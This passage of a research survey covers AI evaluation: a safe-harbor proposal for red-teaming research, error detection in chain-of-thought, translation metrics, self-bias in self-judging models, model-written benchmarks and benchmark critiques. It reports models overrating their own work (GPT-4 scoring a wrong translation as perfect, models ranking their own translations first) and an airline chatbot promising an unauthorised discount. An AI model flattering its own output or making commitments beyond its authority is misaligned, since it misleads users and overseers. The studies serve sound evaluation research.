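Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that this discourages useful research. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The paper's 23 authors included Yang, then still at UCSB, but not Wang. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, while he was studying whether its image generator copies existing pictures. The paper's account of how such risks affect research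 is based on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and it leaves out people who were deterred from such research altogether.

They asked companies to make two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, including under US laws against computer hacking and against bypassing copyright protection.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal and restores any account it suspended by mistake.

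In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether researchers had acted in good faith. Some companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security flaws, but generally not those who tested for hate speech, misinformation or other harmful output.

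The paper argues that attackers who posed as researchers could still be punished, because the legal protection would apply only to people who had followed the rules, which a court could check afterwards. Account suspensions are harder, because a company has to decide quickly who is a genuine researcher. The paper proposes that universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, but acknowledges that a company could still choose only friendly partners. As an alternative, it suggests an appeals process with published criteria, which would help only after a suspension.

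Under the proposal, a company would promise not to sue, but it could not protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The authors say governments would have to provide that protection, for instance for tests that might produce illegal images.

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to research on "model vulnerability" and academic research on model safety, though the paper describes the scope as unclear. The paper's March 2024 comparison of seven companies records no similar change at the other six.

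### Errors inside the model's computation

All the tests so far use a model's output or the probabilities it gives to words. At Meta, Yang worked on a method for finding mistakes in the model's internal computation. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before giving an answer. Yang is the third of five authors, and Wang had no part in it. Yang's *cv* lists both this paper and the safe harbor proposal as oral presentations at major conferences.

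The method has four stages:

1. The team replaces some of the model's internal components with substitutes trained to do the same job. Each substitute uses only 128 of 131,072 possible features at a time, and some of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as multiplication.
2. For each reasoning step, a program draws a graph of how the input words and active features influenced the model's output.
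3. The program reduces the graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features were active, how strongly, and how densely they were connected.
4. A classifier trained on correct and incorrect steps uses these numbers to predict whether a new step is wrong.

The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, with true-or-false logic, arithmetic and the grade-school maths problems that Xinyi Wang and colleagues had used. In the table, the first two columns of figures show the percentage chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how many correct steps the new method would wrongly flag if set to catch 95% of the errors.

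| Task | Best earlier method | New method | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 37% |
| Grade-school maths | 62.6 | 70.2 | 80% |

The new method performed best on every task, but it is far from a usable error detector. Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, or about 12 in every 1,000. Catching 11 of those 12 would mean also flagging roughly 370 correct steps.

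Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct two mistakes. In one, the model had to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied by 7 too early. When the team switched off an unusually active feature linked to multiplication, the model added the remaining 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In the other, they strengthened a multiplication feature to correct a mistake with a minus sign. These repairs suggest that the features helped cause the errors, but two chosen examples cannot show how often such a repair would work.

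Errors also differed from task to task. A classifier trained only on arithmetic scored 57.0 on the grade-school problems, below the best earlier method, though training on all three tasks raised the score to 70.6. The labels for the grade-school problems came from a larger Llama model, so some may be wrong. The team tested only one model, and the method takes far more computing than simpler checks. They present it as a tool for studying why reasoning fails, not for checking a chatbot's answers as it writes them.

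## Measuring the quality and ability of models

### Scoring text without human ratings

Older automatic metrics for translation, such as BLEU, count the words a translation shares with a human reference, so they give lower scores to good translations that use different words. Some newer metrics, such as COMET, are trained on human ratings of translations, but few tasks have such ratings. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2022), Xu, Tuan, Saxon, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a metric without human ratings.

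Their metric, SEScore, learns from good sentences that a program has deliberately damaged:

1. The program makes up to five random changes to a sentence. It inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps words, and no change overlaps an earlier one.
2. After each change, a language model estimates whether the sentences before and after it imply each other. If the probability is at least 90% in both directions, the error is minor and costs 1 point. Otherwise it is severe and costs 5.
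3. The penalties add up to a score between 0 and −25.
4. Another model learns to predict this score from the original sentence and the damaged one.

The penalties come from a scheme that professional raters use for translations, but a model estimates the severity of each error.

Once trained, SEScore compares real translations with a reference. In one example, the reference said that applying for visas was becoming more convenient for Chinese citizens. A faulty translation read "Chinese citizens are becoming more and more convenient to apply for visas", which uses similar words but wrongly describes the citizens as convenient. Human raters gave the full sentence −6.7 and SEScore gave it −6.3. For a better translation, the scores were −1.7 and −1.8. BERTScore, a metric that matches words by meaning, ranked the faulty translation above the better one. This example was chosen to show where other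 metrics fail, but the paper also includes examples where SEScore fails. Raters gave one translation of more than 100 words −25, the worst possible score, while SEScore gave it −3.6.

The team also counted how often SEScore put two translations in the same order as human raters did. On Chinese-to-English translations from 2020, its Kendall correlation was 0.261, which means the order was right for about 63% of pairs. COMET scored 0.256 and BERTScore 0.228. Over four tests, SEScore beat COMET twice and lost twice, so it matched a metric trained on human ratings, but neither was reliable for single sentences. SEScore was better at comparing whole translation systems, because errors partly cancel out over many sentences. Its correlation with human scores for systems was 0.684 on the same 2020 data, but fell to about zero when the team trained it to treat every error as minor.

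SEScore gives a translation a single score, so a user cannot see what is wrong with it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *INSTRUCTSCORE*, a metric that also lists the errors. They had GPT-4 write sentences with a set number, type and severity of errors and explain each error, then fine-tuned LLaMA, an open Meta model, on the results. The metric sometimes contradicted itself or reported errors that did not exist. The team therefore had it write several reports on each of a set of real translations, used GPT-4 to pick the most consistent reports, and trained it again on those.

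The table shows InstructScore's report on a translated news item about student inventions. The reference translation mentions "diagnosing disease through breath" and finding the source of smog.

| Wording in the translation | Type of error reported | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "judge diseases" | Missing content | Major | −5 |
| "source of fog" | Style | Major | −5 |
| "academic annual meeting" (should be "conference") | Inaccurate wording | Minor | −1 |

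The total is −11. SEScore's training rule would also deduct 5 points for changing "smog" to "fog" if the meaning had changed, but SEScore's output would not show which errors the points were deducted for. InstructScore's report wrongly classes the fog error as one of style, although it changes the meaning, and does not mention that "through breath" is missing.

Three human raters checked InstructScore's reports on 100 translations. They found that 89% of the entries (type, place, severity and explanation) were correct, and that the reports covered 86% of the errors. Agreement among the raters was fairly low, at 0.388 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. On Chinese-to-English translations from 2022, InstructScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.403, compared with 0.428 for a newer version of COMET and 0.382 for GPT-4 used directly as a judge. InstructScore did less well on German.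 It is also not fully independent of GPT-4, because it learned what counts as an error from GPT-4.

### When a model judges its own work

Some systems have a language model criticise its own answer, rewrite it and keep the new version if it gives that version a better score. This works only if the scores are sound. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured self-bias with this formula:

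Bias = (1/n) × Σ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of outputs, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the model's expected score for its output i, and θᵢ is that output's true quality. A positive result means the model overrates its work on average. Overrating and underrating can cancel out, so the team also measured how lopsided the differences were.

In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. Its first attempt reversed the meaning, and GPT-4 and a human rater both scored it −11, so the bias was 0. After two rewrites, the translation still said the mice were developing diabetes. GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0, but the human score was still −11, so the bias had risen to 11.

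The team tested six models on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. They also tested three of the models on maths problems and on writing a text that had to include about 30 given words. Self-bias appeared in every model and task, and generally grew with repeated rewriting. In translation, the "true" scores mostly came from another automatic metric, BLEURT, but a graduate student also rated some of the Yoruba translations by hand. The table shows the bias measured against the student's ratings, on a scale from −25 to 25.

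| Model | First translation | After ten rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The rewrites became more fluent but not more accurate. Choosing among many attempts made the bias worse. The bias of LLaMA 2, a small open model, was 8.8 when it wrote one translation and 20.9 when it wrote 32 and chose the one it rated highest.

A model may prefer its own text because that text is better, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that some earlier research has this problem. Comparing the model's score with an outside score avoids it, but this comparison would also give a positive result for a model that overrates every system's work. To test for this, the team had models score another system's translations, and GPT-4 and Gemini underrated them. After each model reworded the translations in its own style, its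 scores became more generous relative to the translations' quality. This points to a preference for familiar style, although the rewording also made the translations worse.

Two things reduced the bias:

- **Outside feedback.** The team replaced the model's own criticism with InstructScore's. GPT-4 then corrected the sentence about the mice, and its human score rose from −11 to −1. But InstructScore could see the reference translation, which someone who needs a translation would not have.
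- **Larger models.** The bias of the largest LLaMA 2 model levelled off after about five rewrites, while that of the two smaller ones kept growing.

### Tests written by models

At Google, Xu went from studying models that grade their own answers to studying models that also write the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages with little online text, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote the texts ranked the translations.

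This study measures self-bias differently, as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it. First place is 1, so a negative number now means self-preference. In the first column of figures, an independent metric graded the translations, so any bias came from the model's choice of texts. In the second, the model both chose the texts and graded the translations.

| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and graded |
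|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.09 | −0.55 |

On average, each model ranked its own translations first. Claude ranked its own about half a place higher than the other two models did. These figures probably overstate the bias somewhat, because the other models also favoured their own translations, which tended to lower their rivals' rankings. The study has no human ratings of these translations to show which model was best.

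Xu and colleagues link the bias to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts were highly repetitive, and Gemini translated these texts better than the other models did. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because none of Claude's texts were highly repetitive and Claude had the largest combined bias, most of which came from grading. The bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English, where their texts were more varied. Using only the most varied texts also reduced the part of the bias that came from the choice of texts.

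Tests are also often too easy. Good translation systems make few mistakes on ordinary text, so their scores are hard to tell apart. *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MT-breaker, a program that copies how experts look for weaknesses. A language model reads a system's translation of a text, then rewrites the original text to make it harder to translate. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version with the worst translation. For example, a pilot's remark about practising "stalls and slow flight" became one about "stalls and spins, and then some unusual attitudes", where "attitudes" means the angle of the aircraft.

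The table compares ways of producing English test texts. Both scores are out of 100 and come from language models.

| Test texts | Quality of translations | Naturalness of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Existing texts | 90 | 93 |
| Texts a model wrote in one go | 82 | 57 |
| MT-breaker, starting from existing texts | 68 | 83 |
| MT-breaker, starting from nothing | 45 | 30 |

Starting from existing texts gave the best balance. The hardest texts were often contrived, and human annotators marked some of them as untranslatable. Professional translators, like machines, did worse on the difficult texts.

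Texts that MT-breaker wrote to be hard for one system were easier for others. Those aimed at Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its score from 89 to 77, but lowered OpenAI's o4-mini's only from 92 to 86. MT-breaker can therefore show where one system is weak, but a single set of its texts is not a fair way to rank several systems.

### The case against fixed tests

Saxon's criticism of benchmarks goes further. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, a paper on which Wang is also an author, argue that a fixed set of questions has three faults:

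- **It wears out.** Developers tune models to do well on it, and its questions end up in later training data, so a high score may reflect memorization.
- **It does not show a general ability.** A scholar and an answer key can both score 100% on an exam, but the answer key understands nothing. Calling a test one of "reasoning" does not prove that it requires reasoning.
- **It does not predict how a model will do in a particular job.** A Canadian court held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. The authors doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted this.

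"Benchmarks as Microscopes: A Call for Model Metrology" proposes a separate discipline, "model metrology", named after the science of measurement. It compares current practice to the early days of the microscope, when scientists built their own instruments before specialists took over. It argues that good tests would cover a narrow task whose rules an expert can state, generate new cases each time, and be easy for others to run on their own models. To test an airline's chatbot, for example, a language model could play a prankster, a confused customer or an angry stranded passenger, and a program could check the chatbot's replies against a list of company rules.

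This would test the chatbot's actual job. In the last step, a program can easily check a price, but deciding whether a vague reply amounts to a promise takes some understanding of language. If another language model makes that decision, its biases can affect the result. Saxon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of using models to judge models, and accept that newly generated tests will also become outdated. They also note that most automatically generated tests cover toy problems, with programming as the main exception.

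Saxon had already worked on *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), which introduced T2IScoreScore, a benchmark for metrics that judge whether a generated picture matches its prompt. Researchers usually check such metrics against people's ratings, but T2IScoreScore groups pictures by the number of errors in them. If the prompt asks for a red cube on a blue ball, a picture with both colours wrong has more errors than one with a single wrong colour. A good metric should rank the pictures by number of errors and give clearly different scores to pictures with different errors. Each prompt has 4 to 76 pictures, which allows 93,000 comparisons in total. Metrics that need more computation because they use large models to examine a picture did not beat simple ones that measure how closely picture and prompt match.

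### What happened to MMLU-Pro

*MMLU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark from Chen's lab at Waterloo, offers a test of Saxon's argument. Like TabFact, which Chen co-wrote as a student, it is a fixed set of questions with known answers. It replaces MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, which had become too easy for the best models. Its questions are harder, more often require reasoning in steps, and have ten answer options instead of four.

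Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%, or from 3,008 to about 1,203 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions. It also reduces how much guessing raises the score of a model that can answer some of the questions. A model that could answer 60% and guessed the rest would score 70% with four options but 64% with ten.

At its launch, MMLU-Pro separated models better than MMLU did. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were 1 percentage point apart on MMLU and 9 apart on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro changed both the questions and the number of answer options, so the wider gap does not show how much the extra options helped.

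The need for MMLU-Pro supports Saxon's claim that fixed tests become less useful over time. Adding wrong answers doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a model that has memorized the right answer can pick it out of ten options as easily as out of four. But MMLU-Pro is still useful for purposes other than ranking models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses the full test set to compare methods of estimating whether a model's answer is right. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds even more wrong options to study how a model's internal activity changes as questions get harder.

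Fixed tests can also contain mistakes that make models look less able than they are. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, notes that wrong answer keys often pass from one benchmark to the next. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked 152 answers that three physics benchmarks had counted as wrong. In 148 cases, the benchmark or its grading program was at fault. Removing bad questions and correcting the grading raised scores by an average of 46 percentage points.

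The same audits show why fixed tests are worth keeping. Because the questions stay the same, anyone can find an error, correct it and score old and new models again. Land used the pattern of models' answers to flag suspect questions, and 81% of those flagged had a wrong or debatable answer key, compared with 3% of the rest. Finding such errors is harder when every run has new questions. Fixed tests written by people also avoid the self-bias that Xu found when models wrote their own tests. It is probably best to use corrected fixed tests to compare models over time and new, narrow ones to decide whether a model is fit for a job.

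### How alike models' answers are

Benchmarks whose questions have one right answer cannot measure variety in models' answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Albalak co-wrote, examines how similar different models' answers are when a prompt has many good ones. In its best-known example, it reports that models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into just two groups. The paper warns that such sameness could harm human creativity in the long term.

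Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute three of the main results of the Artificial Hivemind paper. To test the claim that models' metaphors for time fall into two groups, they labelled what each metaphor compared time to and grouped the answers by several statistical methods. None of these checks supported the claim.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the paper's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, even if the writers are very different. They attribute much, but not all, of the measured similarity to the shared prompt, and they leave open whether the hivemind effect is real.

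The third dispute is about how to make models' answers more varied. *Artificial Hivemind* concludes that developers need to change how they train models, because changing how people use them is not enough. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt alone reliably increased variety.
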